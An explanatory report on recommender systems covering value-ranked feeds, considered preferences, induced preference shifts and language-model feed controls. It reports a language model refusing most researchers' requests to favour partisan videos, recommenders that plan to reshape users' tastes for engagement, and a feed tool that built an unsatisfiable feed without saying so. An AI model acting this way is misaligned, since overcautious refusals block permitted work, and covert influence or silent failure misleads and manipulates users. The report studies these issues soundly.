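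The algorithm favoured posts expressing conservation values, such as tradition and lawfulness, and held back posts about caring and responsibility. This adds to Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' finding that pleasure and novelty were the most common values in people's "For You" feeds. Pleasure can be common in a feed simply because people post about it a lot. Comparing the feed with the available posts separates what users write from what the algorithm promotes.

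Epstein and colleagues' explanation is that people reply to posts they oppose and the algorithm takes the replies as a request for more. The correlation between users' values and the values in posts they engaged with supports this:

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Like | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Reply | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Code the company published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so even rare replies could influence a feed's ranking.

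There is less evidence for this explanation than for the mismatch. The study had value labels for only 961 acts of engagement, by 149 people. If replies made up 6.8% of these, as they did of engagement in the study overall, the figures in the bottom row are based on about 65 replies. The posts that drew the most engagement across the whole platform also expressed values closer to Republicans' than to Democrats', so the algorithm may have been responding to what was popular overall rather than to each user's own arguments. Epstein told 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026) that X might simply have more right-wing content. The study was observational, and it took place just before a presidential election, when people probably had more to argue about than usual. To test the explanation, X could stop counting replies for a random group of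 users and see whether the mismatch shrinks.

### Letting users choose

Schwartz's list leaves out things that people care about in a feed, such as humour and accuracy. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) offered a wider choice. They started with 145 values from six existing lists, three from psychology and three about online platforms. They removed values that a single post can't express, such as diversity of content, and merged those that tended to appear in the same posts, which left 78. Their browser extension fetches about 70 posts from a user's X feed, has a language model label each value as absent, weak or strong, and reorders the posts within five to ten seconds. In a check on 12 of the values, the model's labels matched human raters' judgments of whether a value was present 81.2% of the time.

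Of 12 people who tried both the full library and a single list, 10 preferred the library. In a larger experiment, 257 people got either the library or one list, and the library changed what they asked for. The average weight on equality was 0.50 among people whose single list included it, but 0.07 among people with the library, who may have used closer matches such as "broadminded" or "care, compassion, empathy". People with one list often named values they couldn't find, and the library contained about two-thirds of these.

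The library uses a looser definition of a value. One of the entries people most wanted less of was "Spam, Reposts, Bots", which is not a guiding principle in life. The library also has no equivalent of Schwartz's circle to show which choices conflict. The average user of the full library set weights for about 38 values. People found it much harder to recognise a feed after moving two sliders than after moving one, so it is doubtful that many could tell how each of 38 weights affected their feed.

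When people can choose what they see, they may choose to hear only from people like themselves. Epstein has warned of "value echo chambers", and the earlier audit of Twitter found that a feed ranked by users' answers had fewer posts from the other political side. But people with opposing opinions can share values. Both sides of an argument about immigration may appeal to caring or to security, and one of the 13 interviewees liked the sliders for bringing up opponents' views in a form other than "rage-bait".

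How often that happens is unknown, because the experiments on value-ranked feeds tested recognition and people's choice of weights and did not measure how one-sided the feeds became. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far users can move any value from the normal range, so that nobody could mute an opposing value completely. This limit would protect variety, but it would also override users' choices, which the sliders were meant to avoid.

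### Choosing for users

Users may not choose goals that concern society more than themselves. Someone who enjoys despising the other party has little reason to reduce the number of hostile posts they see, even if everyone would be better off if all users did. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports an experiment in which a browser extension made the choice for volunteers, moving posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in their X feeds for a week. Seeing more of these posts made people feel colder towards the other party, and seeing fewer made them feel warmer.

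Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, gave language models a social goal in plain words. They split the YouTube viewing histories of 97 Americans into 9,848 overlapping sessions of ten videos, and paired each session with the 30 videos that YouTube recommended alongside its last video. Three language models reordered the 30 videos, following one of two instructions. The first was only to match the person's history, and the second was also to broaden the range of topics and political views and move conspiratorial or extreme videos down.

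The main results come from sessions with right-leaning histories, because the data had few left-leaning ones. Each figure is an AUC, so anything above 0.5 means that the order favours that kind of video. The ranges cover the three models:

| Kind of video | YouTube's order | Match the history | Match the history, with social goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiratorial or extreme | 0.48 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.24–0.43 |
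| On the person's main topics | 0.51 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.54–0.55 |
| Most like what they watched next | 0.50 | 0.58–0.63 | 0.51–0.55 |

When told only to personalise, two of the three models promoted extreme videos, and all three made the top of the list more politically one-sided. Adding the social goals made those two models demote extreme videos and reduced the shift towards one-sidedness in all three, but it also removed much of the gain in relevance. The reordered lists were still at least as relevant as YouTube's order by these measures. However, YouTube doesn't aim for similarity to past viewing, and nobody watched the reordered lists.

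The labels were also imprecise. Human judges agreed with the labelling model on only 62% of the videos it labelled conspiratorial or extreme, and the judges often disagreed with each other at first. A platform that demoted everything with that label would also demote many ordinary political videos.

The method's ease also makes it risky. Changing a few sentences of the instruction changed what people would see, and a government could just as easily order a platform to promote lawfulness and bury criticism. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recognise that platforms or governments could use value ranking to force their values on people. The maker of the language model also has some influence. When Ghasemian and colleagues asked the models to favour partisan videos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 590 of 600 requests. Many people would approve of those refusals, but neither the platform nor its users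 chose them.

Giving users the controls reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because most people never change such settings and the platform has to choose a default for them. On X, ranking by engagement favours some values over others, so it isn't a neutral default. A reasonable compromise is for the platform to publish its chosen goals and let users change the weights.

In a field experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, William Brady and colleagues tested a way to reduce hostility without ranking posts by their values. They randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed the newest first, and one reduced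 the influence of extreme users who post a lot.

Compared with the newest-first feed, the engagement feed raised moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. It also made people think their network was more hostile to the other party. The feed that gave extreme users less weight showed less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, and after the election, people with that feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

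In *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (Kellogg Insight, 2026), Brady says the team made no "top-down decision about content itself" and only evened out how much each user was heard. But according to Northwestern, the design also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely, which does involve judging content. Either way, the researchers chose the goal, whether civility or a fairer hearing for quieter users.

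Participants in the Bluesky study enjoyed a feed built around the researchers' goal more than one built around predicted engagement, although they had chosen neither. The researchers asked them about their experience over several weeks, unlike in the tests of value sliders. But Bluesky's users lean left, and enjoyment is only one measure of how well a feed serves someone. In the earlier experiment that hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit, symptoms of anxiety and depression got worse.

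## Considered preferences and preferences that change

In the experiments on Bluesky and on toxic posts, researchers chose how to change people's feeds and asked them afterwards how they felt. A platform could instead aim to satisfy each user's considered preferences. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), who argue for recommenders built on large language models, define these as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control.

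In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1971) distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have a certain desire. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) applies the distinction to recommenders. Someone may want to click on a headline about what a 1990s celebrity looks like now, but wish such headlines didn't attract them.

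A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. An actor preparing to play a gambler might want to feel the urge to bet but not want to place a bet. Frankfurt calls the stronger wish, for a desire to move you to act, a "second-order volition", as Sider explains in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A person with no such wishes is a "wanton", who doesn't care which desires they act on. Few people are wantons about everything, but many probably don't care whether they want cat videos or dog videos, so second-order volitions don't determine how to rank much of a feed.

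Considered preferences, which are what people would choose with better information, cover more of what users want than preferences about what to want. A cook would pick a clearer video about broth if he knew it existed, even though he has no view about which broth videos he should want. The two kinds of preference can also conflict. A man who believes in a fad diet may sincerely want to crave celery, but he would drop the diet if he had better information.

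### The argument for following them

The case for ranking by considered preferences has three premises:

1. People often choose with poor information, few options or weak self-control.
2. They would disown many of the choices they make this way.
3. A system that acts for a user should follow what the user would endorse.

Brown supports the first two with the example of someone who scrolls past one video and stops at another for twelve seconds. The viewer may enjoy such videos and want more. The video may also have caught his eye although he thinks it a waste of time, he may have watched it because he hated it, or his spouse may have been talking to him. Brown argues that this kind of watching is barely a decision, so there is often no choice for the user to endorse.

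The first premise mostly fails for a nurse who comes home from a twelve-hour shift and watches puppy clips for half an hour. She knows what the clips are like and could search for something else. Her tiredness is her reason for wanting something light, not evidence that her self-control has failed. The second premise also fails if she would say on her day off that the clips were just what she needed. If she had meant to stop at midnight but watched until two, she might regret the last two hours without regretting her choice of clips. A system acting for her should then show the same clips and help her stop on time, rather than replace them with documentaries.

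A student tells the app that he wants chemistry lectures, then watches football highlights whenever he opens it. The first premise can apply to his request as well as to his viewing, so what looks like weak self-control may not be. He may never have sat through a chemistry lecture, or he may have asked for them to please his parents, like a lawyer in Brown's paper who chose her career to please hers and really wants to paint. If he would still choose lectures after trying a few, he would probably reject at least some of the football. If he would rather use a textbook and relax with football afterwards, the system should ignore his request.

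The third premise needs care even if he wants to learn from videos. A lecture he closes after a minute does him no good, so a lively ten-minute explanation may be the better recommendation, as in Anwar and colleagues' example of the drama and the documentary. The system should aim for what the user would endorse, but it still has to predict what he will watch.

Poor information may also be less of a problem than the first premise suggests, at least when people judge a particular item. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reports that when MovieLens members guessed how they would rate a film, the guess predicted their later rating better than all the recommender's signals combined. Adding the guess to those signals cut the forecasting error by a quarter. But members ignored most requests for a guess. Ratings also show how much someone liked a film, which may differ from whether they would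 choose it on reflection.

Some philosophers reject the usual reason for the third premise, that people are better off when their preferences are satisfied. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that recommender systems lack a coherent foundation of this kind. But the premise can rest on the weaker claim that if a system is supposed to act on someone's behalf, that person should be able to approve of what it does, whether or not approval always makes them better off.

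### An experiment with ideal preferences

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) compared recommendations based on people's "actual" preferences with ones based on their "ideal" preferences, meaning the preferences they would like to have. An ideal preference is close to a second-order desire. It only approximates a considered preference, because the researchers didn't give people more information or options before asking.

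The researchers first showed 898 people 52 social media posts linking to news articles. For each article, people rated on a 100-point scale how much they "ACTUALLY" wanted to read it and how much they would "IDEALLY" want to. They also said how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later. The researchers then trained models to use the read-now and save-for-later answers about 42 of the articles to predict each person's actual and ideal ratings of the other ten.

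In the preregistered main study, 6,488 new people answered the same two questions about the 42 articles. The system then recommended one of the other ten articles to each person. People were randomly assigned to get the article with the highest predicted actual rating, the one with the highest predicted ideal rating, or one picked at random from the ten. They chose whether to read the recommended article or a random one instead, but the researchers then had everyone read the recommended one.

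Both kinds of personal recommendation beat random ones on every measure. The two models often picked the same article, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom they differed:

| Measure | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
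| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People clicked less on the ideal-preference articles and enjoyed them less, but felt they gained more from them. They also thought a company recommending such articles cared more about their interests.

Feeling better off is weak evidence of being better off. The ideal-preference model favoured an article of personal finance tips, while the other model favoured one about a paternity scandal. Readers may say that finance tips helped them because such tips are meant to help, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone later saved money. The payments were hypothetical, and in a pilot study almost half the participants said they would pay nothing.

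The comparison may also favor ideal preferences, because the model of actual preferences wasn't very accurate. The researchers simulated both kinds of recommendation for people in the training study, whose real ratings they knew. The ideal-preference articles scored 14.8 points higher on ideal ratings and only 4.4 points lower on actual ratings. A platform with years of click data could predict actual preferences much more accurately, so ideal-preference recommendations would be less likely to match its feed on enjoyment. The researchers expect better data to enlarge the effects they found, which could include the benefits as well as the loss of clicks.

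On a real app, people who skip an article get nothing from it, so the lower click rate would reduce the benefit to users. Those who read an article gained a similar amount whether or not they had chosen to read it. But each person read only one article, and someone who feels better off after one set of finance tips may not want them every morning.

### Is it paternalistic?

Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. Nobody can observe what the nurse would choose with full information and perfect self-control, so someone at the platform has to guess, and may substitute their own idea of a worthwhile evening for hers. If she complains, the platform can reply that she would have approved on reflection.

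Khambatta and colleagues answer that their system learned each person's own ideal, whereas the usual nudge towards saving for retirement needs a designer to decide what is good for everybody. That is a fair reply where the predictions are right, but the models missed people's ideal ratings by an average of 24 points out of 100, and when the system guesses someone's ideals wrongly, it still overrides their choice.

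Users could correct such guesses if they set the aim themselves. Khambatta and colleagues suggest controls that let people ask for more about retirement savings and less celebrity gossip, whatever they click on. Lazar and colleagues propose that the system keep a plain-language description of the user's aims, which the user could read and edit. Few people use the controls platforms offer now, but Brown points out that this evidence comes from buttons such as "see fewer posts like this" and may not apply to more ambitious tools.

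People should also be able to change their minds, but it is hard to say how quickly a change should take effect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget the rule and order fast food. Obeying would make the rule useless, but refusing would let her earlier decision override her present one. One compromise is a delay, as in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment, where new time limits took effect the next day.

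The impulsive self's preferences may also matter in their own right. The crisps model counts only what the reflective self gets from a session, but the same person both enjoys the crisps and regrets them. In Khambatta and colleagues' study, the articles that left readers feeling better off were half a point less enjoyable. Someone might accept that trade-off on a Sunday but refuse it after a night shift. A user could reasonably ask for a mix of lectures and puppies.

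In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) describe short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values as layers of preference, and doubt that any one layer should automatically have authority. They propose instead to limit how much conflict a system may cause between the layers over time. They suggest several ways to calculate that conflict but haven't tried them on users.

### Making a user easier to please

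So far, this report has described a user's considered preference as something that already exists, even if it is hard to find. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people partly form their preferences by choosing. After choosing between two options, people often value the chosen one more and the other less than before, mainly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. Recommenders repeatedly offer users such choices. When recommendations change what a user wants, the change is called a preference shift.

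Suppose an app plans a cook's feed for two weeks and is scored by his engagement. In the first week, he would give cooking lessons 6 points and videos of shouting chefs 4. If he watches lessons that week, his tastes stay the same. If he watches shouting chefs, he gets used to them, and by the second week he gives them 10 points and lessons only 1.

Two weeks of lessons earn 6 + 6 = 12 points, and two weeks of shouting chefs earn 4 + 10 = 14. A system that maximises total engagement will therefore show him the shouting chefs, although he likes them less at first. It earns 2 points less in the first week but makes him easier to please in the second. Nobody has to program it to change people, because changes in his tastes affect the total it maximises.

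Longer plans make this worse, since the app gains 4 extra points in every later week. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for users who can change only once. If the changed user gives a higher average score than the unchanged one ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

A system that planned only one week ahead would choose the lessons, because they score 6 in the first week and shouting chefs score 4. But if shouting chefs had scored 7 that week, it would have chosen them and changed his tastes. Short-sighted systems also favour clickbait, since they don't account for the later loss of users' trust. Changing how far ahead a system plans therefore removes some bad incentives and can create others.

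### Whose preferences count?

The same two feeds get different scores depending on which version of the cook judges them:

| Who judges | Lessons | Shouting chefs |
|---|---|---|
| His current self in each week | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 10 = 14 |
| His earlier self | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| His later self | 6 + 6 = 12 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

Going by the current self's preferences rewards the app for changing them, though it seems natural because he is the one watching the video. Going by the later self's preferences rewards this even more, since his dislike of the first week no longer counts. The usual argument for the later self is that people judge better in hindsight, but this is less convincing when the app has influenced the preferences he uses to judge it.

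His earlier self would choose the lessons, but relying on earlier tastes carries a risk. If he had started as a fan of shouting chefs and then tired of them, a system that followed his earlier tastes would keep showing them and might steer him back to liking them, which Carroll and colleagues call "lock-in". Asking him again every few months might not help, because by then he may have learned to want what the system shows him.

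Serving someone's earlier preferences can even give a system a reason to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him to become a poet and remain one, however miserable it made him.

We also can't tell from the numbers whether a change is bad. Suppose the app had shown the cook opera instead of shouting chefs, with every score the same. He would struggle through the first week and love the second, and many people would say the app had been good for him. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that a different story could be told about their own examples, with identical mathematics, in which the influence seems welcome.

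Considered preference doesn't settle the matter either. Unlike his earlier self, the cook who has come to love opera knows what it is like, but he has also spent two weeks under the app's influence. Someone has to decide which of the two is closer to choosing under good conditions.

### Estimating and penalising the shift

An earlier paper from the same group, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), gives a method for limiting preference shifts without first deciding which ones are good. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues want platforms to predict, before launching a new recommender, how it would change its users.

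The method starts with a model of how preferences evolve. It represents a user's preferences as a list of numbers, and the user's engagement with an item as the dot product of that list with the item's own. Nobody can observe the preferences, so a neural network estimates them from the items the user saw and chose. A formula turns the estimate into a probability for each possible next choice, and training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit what people chose. The researchers can then simulate a new recommender. They let it offer items, have the model predict the user's choice, add that choice to the history and repeat.

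Preferences would also change without the recommender, so the method needs a baseline. The researchers define "natural" change as what would happen if the user got random recommendations. As a second, cruder baseline they use the preferences that the user started with. They then train the recommender to maximise:

r(current) + ν₁ × r(initial) + ν₂ × r(natural)

Each r is the user's engagement with the chosen items, measured under one set of preferences, and ν₁ and ν₂ are the weights on the two baselines. The formula penalizes items that please the user only because the system has changed the user's preferences. Suppose both weights are 1 and random videos would not change the cook's tastes. The lessons then score 12 + 12 + 12 = 36 and the shouting chefs score 14 + 8 + 8 = 30, so the system shows the lessons.

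The researchers tested the method on simulated users. These are the results for recommenders that planned ahead, with all three terms weighted equally:

| Engagement judged by | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the system drove users towards one narrow set of tastes and gave them items that their original selves would have valued at about zero. The penalty prevented most of this. These systems trained directly on the simulated users. When the researchers trained a penalised system on the learned model instead, as a real platform might have to do, the three scores were similar, at 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43.

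The loss of engagement is about 30%, which the paper describes as slight, although Kuaishou's engineers work for gains of a third of a percent. The loss might be smaller in practice, because the simulation was designed to reward shifting people's tastes. Facebook (2021) found that its recommender could amplify the preferences of users who behaved in certain ways. In an experiment there, a change that reduced exposure to problematic content raised overall engagement by 2%.

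The method's main weakness is that it defines a preference as whatever drives the user's next choice. If the cook already watches shouting chefs every night against his better judgement, both baselines include them, and the penalty discourages the system from changing the habit. A random feed is also an odd standard for what is natural, since people's tastes normally develop through friends, school and their own searching. The penalty applies as much to developing a taste for opera as to developing one for shouting chefs. The researchers accept that it will discourage some harmless changes, and they warn against a system that tries to keep people's preferences fixed.

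Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, come closer to that aim. They design an algorithm that picks a mix of content to keep a user's preferences roughly where they started, if the available content is varied enough. They judge success by the initial preferences, so the user in their model stays satisfied, but a real user who would have outgrown those preferences might not.

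### Changes that people would welcome

A more cautious rule is to influence users only when every version of them would prefer the result to having no system at all. Carroll and colleagues proposed this in 2024, along with an example in which it fails. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some, he will become a believer and want them all the time. No policy except doing nothing satisfies both Bob as he is now and Bob as he would become.

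Kanwal and Tran object that such a rule would often recommend doing nothing in real life too, and they regard influence as unavoidable. They would allow influence that the person later endorses, within limits on how far the system may move people's preferences. Endorsement adds little protection by itself, because the Bob who believes in conspiracies would give it gladly. Protection therefore depends mostly on the limits, and Kanwal and Tran leave open how tight these should be.

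Second-order desires, or desires about what to want, offer a way to distinguish the cook's coming to like opera from his coming to like shouting chefs. He may want to like opera and not want to like shouting chefs, and he can say so before the feed changes his tastes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't directly represent preferences about one's own future preferences, and they suggest adding them.

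Asking users in advance what they want would miss changes they hadn't thought to request. Brown describes a BBC journalist, Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. She would probably not have seen these if both services had shown her only what she asked for. Brown suggests that a platform could tell users about a pattern it has found and ask whether they want more like it. The platform would also need to explain where the pattern came from, because people can draw false conclusions about themselves from recommendations that only reflect the neighbourhood they live in.

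## Telling a recommender what to show in plain language

For years, most platforms gave users only fixed controls over their feeds, such as a "not interested" button, a list of topics to tick or a box for words to mute. A cook who was tired of seeing shouting chefs usually had nowhere to type that. Since late 2025, several large platforms have begun to accept requests in users' own words, which language models can turn into changes to the feed. This solves some, but not all, of the problems with the older controls.

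### Why buttons did so little

Mozilla's *Does this button work?* describes a randomised experiment on YouTube's controls by the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Between December 2021 and June 2022, 22,722 volunteers ran a browser extension that, for most of them, added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Depending on the group, pressing it sent YouTube one of four standard signals or, in the placebo group, nothing. Research assistants then judged whether later recommendations resembled the videos people had rejected. Each signal prevented only some of these unwanted recommendations:

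| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

One user removed a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch every week. A week later, YouTube was recommending a video about a father who drank a lava lamp, and after three months it was still recommending videos about similar medical scares.

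In its *Quantitative study*, which explains the method, Mozilla concedes that one press of a button perhaps shouldn't remove a subject permanently, and that people may have kept watching similar videos after pressing it. YouTube also couldn't tell from a press whether the user objected to that one video, its channel, medical stories or alarming titles.

Most volunteers hardly used the controls. Only 6,147 rejected even one video, although about a sixth of all volunteers were in a group without the extra button. The volunteers cared enough to install the extension, so ordinary users probably reject videos less often.

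A different problem with muting keywords is that filters match words rather than meanings. One Bluesky user interviewed for *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) had muted 30 keywords to avoid politics and still saw political posts. Another liked an academic's posts about research but not those about football, and found keyword filters too crude to separate them.

### From critiques to conversations

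Some early recommenders let users respond to a suggestion by saying how the next one should differ, which researchers call critiquing. Entree, a 1990s guide to Chicago restaurants, let people ask for somewhere cheaper, nicer or quieter than the one shown. If a restaurant costs $40 a head and the user presses "cheaper", a critiquing system drops everything at $40 or more, then shows the remaining restaurant most like the first.

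Critiquing suits people who can't describe what they want but can see what is wrong with a recommendation. But designers have to choose the possible complaints in advance. That works for complaints about price in a restaurant guide, which can store prices, but a video app is unlikely to have a field for "like this, but easier for beginners".

A language model can interpret that request without such a field. It can also keep track of a conversation and interpret "shorter" as shorter than the last video it suggested. But Carroll and colleagues point out that many conversational recommenders make suggestions only inside a chat window and leave the ordinary feed unchanged. The cook could have a useful conversation about ramen at lunchtime and still see a shouting chef when he opens his feed that night.

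### Choosing what to ask

A system that can talk can also ask questions. In active elicitation, it chooses the question whose answer it expects to tell it most about what the user wants. The usual measure is the expected fall in entropy, which is a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Each p is the probability of one possible want. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

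Suppose that the cook types "something about broth". The system thinks there is a 50% chance that he wants a quick recipe, a 25% chance that he wants a lesson in technique and a 25% chance that he wants a history of the dish. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. Assume that he would say yes to cooking tonight only if he wanted the recipe. Three possible questions then compare as follows:

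| Question | Chance of "yes" | Expected entropy afterwards | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you want to cook it tonight? | 50% | 0.50 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Do you want the history of the dish? | 25% | 0.69 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Do you want a good video? | 100% | 1.50 bits | 0 bits |

The system should first ask about cooking tonight. If he says yes, he wants the recipe, and if he says no, one more question is enough to identify what he wants. This takes 1.5 questions on average, compared with 1.75 if the system starts by asking about history.

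The advantage disappears if the system can ask only once. Without asking, its best guess is the recipe, which is right half the time. Either of the first two questions raises that to 75%. A system limited to one question should therefore also consider which answers would change what it shows, and whether a better guess is worth the interruption.

MovieLens members ignored most requests to guess how they would rate a film, and Kuaishou's users ignore nearly all of its questionnaires. But those requests reached people who were busy with something else. Someone who has just typed "something about broth" may be more willing to answer the system's questions. Some of the people El Malki and colleagues interviewed suggested refining their feeds by chatting with the system as they read.

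### CTRL-Rec: adding the request to the ranking score

CTRL-Rec, the system that Carroll and colleagues built, lets a typed request change an ordinary recommender's results. It adds one term to the usual weighted sum of predictions:

score(u, i, r) = base score(u, i) + w_control × v(u, i, r)

The base score for user u and item i comes mostly from predicted engagement. The new term, v, estimates how satisfied the user would be with the item given the request, r. The weight w_control sets how much the request counts.

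Asking a language model to estimate v directly would take one judgement per item, so a single request to a catalogue of ten million videos would need ten million judgements. CTRL-Rec instead trains a cheaper model to imitate the judgements:

1. A language model, Gemini, invents requests that MovieLens members might make. They fall into ten types, including passing moods, lasting rules, hopes of developing new tastes, and comparisons such as "like Blade Runner but comedic".
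2. A second model, Llama, judges how well randomly chosen films fit each request, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers use the probability it gives to each rating rather than only the likeliest one. If it gives 4 a probability of 60% and 5 a probability of 40%, the film's score is 4.4.
3. A two-tower model learns from 220,000 of these judgements. One tower reads the user's request and the other reads a summary of the film, and training adjusts both until the dot product of their lists comes close to Llama's score.
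4. As in ordinary retrieval, the system computes the films' lists in advance, so each request needs only one new list.

The researchers estimate that with ten million items and 1,000 simultaneous requests, this would be at least 100 million times as efficient as asking a language model about every item. Because it is so fast, a request can affect which items are retrieved as well as their final order. The value sliders that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested on X could only rearrange posts that X had already selected, which doesn't help someone if none of those posts match their request.

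Suppose that the cook asks a film service for "something gentle about food". His history favours a thriller set in a furious kitchen, with a base score of 0.70, over a quiet drama about a noodle shop, with 0.40. The thriller fits the request poorly (v = 0.2) and the drama fits it well (v = 0.9). Their scores depend on the weight:

| w_control | Kitchen thriller | Noodle-shop drama |
|---|---|---|
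| 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.30 |

The films swap places when 0.70 + 0.2w = 0.40 + 0.9w, which gives a weight of about 0.43. Below that weight, the film that better fits the cook's history still ranks first, and he may reasonably conclude that the box does nothing.

Platforms usually choose such weights by A/B test. If a platform judged the tests by viewing time, and gentle films reduced it, the platform would give gentle films a low weight. Carroll and colleagues suggest that users could set the weight themselves.

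In their experiments, they combined each film's rank by engagement with its rank by fit with the request, because this worked better than adding the raw scores. They set w_control, the weight on fit, to 0.995. If the two weights add up to 1, as they normally do, engagement had a weight of only 0.005. That is still enough to matter in a catalogue of 87,000 films, where a film ranked 20,000 places lower than another by engagement would have to rank about 100 places higher by fit to tie with it.

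The method can handle subtle requests, but it can also miss obvious matches. A request for films with the same "vibe" as *Her* but not about AI produced *Garden State*, *Once* and *Lars and the Real Girl*. "Movies with a green ogre" produced two *Shrek* films, then *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*, even though there are more *Shrek* sequels. All 220,000 training examples came from language models, so v predicts what Llama would treat as a match for a request, and the person who typed it may disagree.

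### What the film tests found

In the first test, which used simulated users, Carroll and colleagues picked two MovieLens members at random and measured how close one member's top ten recommendations could get to the other's. They first tried filters for genre and decade, then also let a language model write requests, with up to three attempts from each starting set of filters. Adding requests removed about 30% to 45% of the distance that remained after the best filters, with larger reductions for members whose tastes differed most.

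This shows how close requests can bring the recommendations to a target list, but real people may not get as close. The simulated user could compare the current list with the target after each attempt, and the researchers kept the best result. People usually turn to a recommender because they don't have ten particular films in mind, so they would have no target to compare against.

In the second test, 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, looked for recommendations based on their own ratings. Each person spent eight minutes using only filters and eight using filters plus typed requests, and the researchers varied which came first.

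| Measure | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
| Could express preferences (out of 7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Easy to control (out of 7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Satisfied with recommendations (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Took a lot of effort (out of 7) | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Films marked "interested" | 14% | 16% |
| Films already watched | 15% | 5% |

The differences in effort and interest were not statistically significant, but the others were. Nineteen people can be enough to detect a large difference when each of them tries both versions, and a three-point rise in how well people could express themselves is large. The rise is unsurprising because people can express a wider range of requests in a text box than with two menus.

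The study is much weaker evidence that requests don't reduce engagement. Interest was slightly higher with requests, but a study this small could easily miss a modest fall. Satisfaction may also have risen partly because a smaller share of the films were ones people had already seen, which a service could achieve by hiding those films. Participants knew which version had the new feature, most were probably keen on films, and none watched a recommended film as part of the test. The study therefore shows that participants liked having the box for eight minutes, but not whether they would use it for a year or enjoy their evenings more.

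In the interviews, people made requests that buttons can't express. One asked for films to watch with a partner, and another wanted something for a group of PhD student friends who like science fiction. A third began with a detailed request, then made it vaguer because she didn't want exactly what she had asked for.

### Feeds built from descriptions

Bonsai, the system that El Malki and colleagues built for Bluesky, makes a separate feed from a user's written description and doesn't use the user's own engagement. A language model, GPT-4o, turns the description into suggested sources, such as accounts and hashtags, and into rules about what to include or limit. The user edits the sources and rules. The model then scores each post from 0 to 10 against the rules and drops any post that scores 0. The user also chooses how much relevance, newness and popularity count.

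Fifteen people used Bonsai for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025 and built 36 feeds. For 15 of the feeds, they asked for less of something, such as outrage or posts about the United States. For 23, they specified a format, such as links to research papers or code. Seven annotators checked a sample of posts against users' instructions and judged 70% relevant, 16% irrelevant and 7% to be posts the system should have excluded.

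One participant liked being able to reply to a post without worrying that the feed would show more like it. Another participant, who followed certain academics out of politeness, no longer had to read all their posts.

Some wants were hard to put into words. One person tried to describe their sense of humour and found it "pretty hard to do".

Another participant wanted to see less of a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write that down, because the people caught up in the conflict couldn't ignore it. People who could recognise a good post but not describe one wanted to give examples instead.

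What participants got out of Bonsai also depended on how much effort they put in. Four worked hard on their feeds and thought it worthwhile. Five made few changes and were content. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either gave up or started again. One of them had asked for posts from people nearby. Bonsai had no location data but built a feed anyway, without making clear that it couldn't meet the request.

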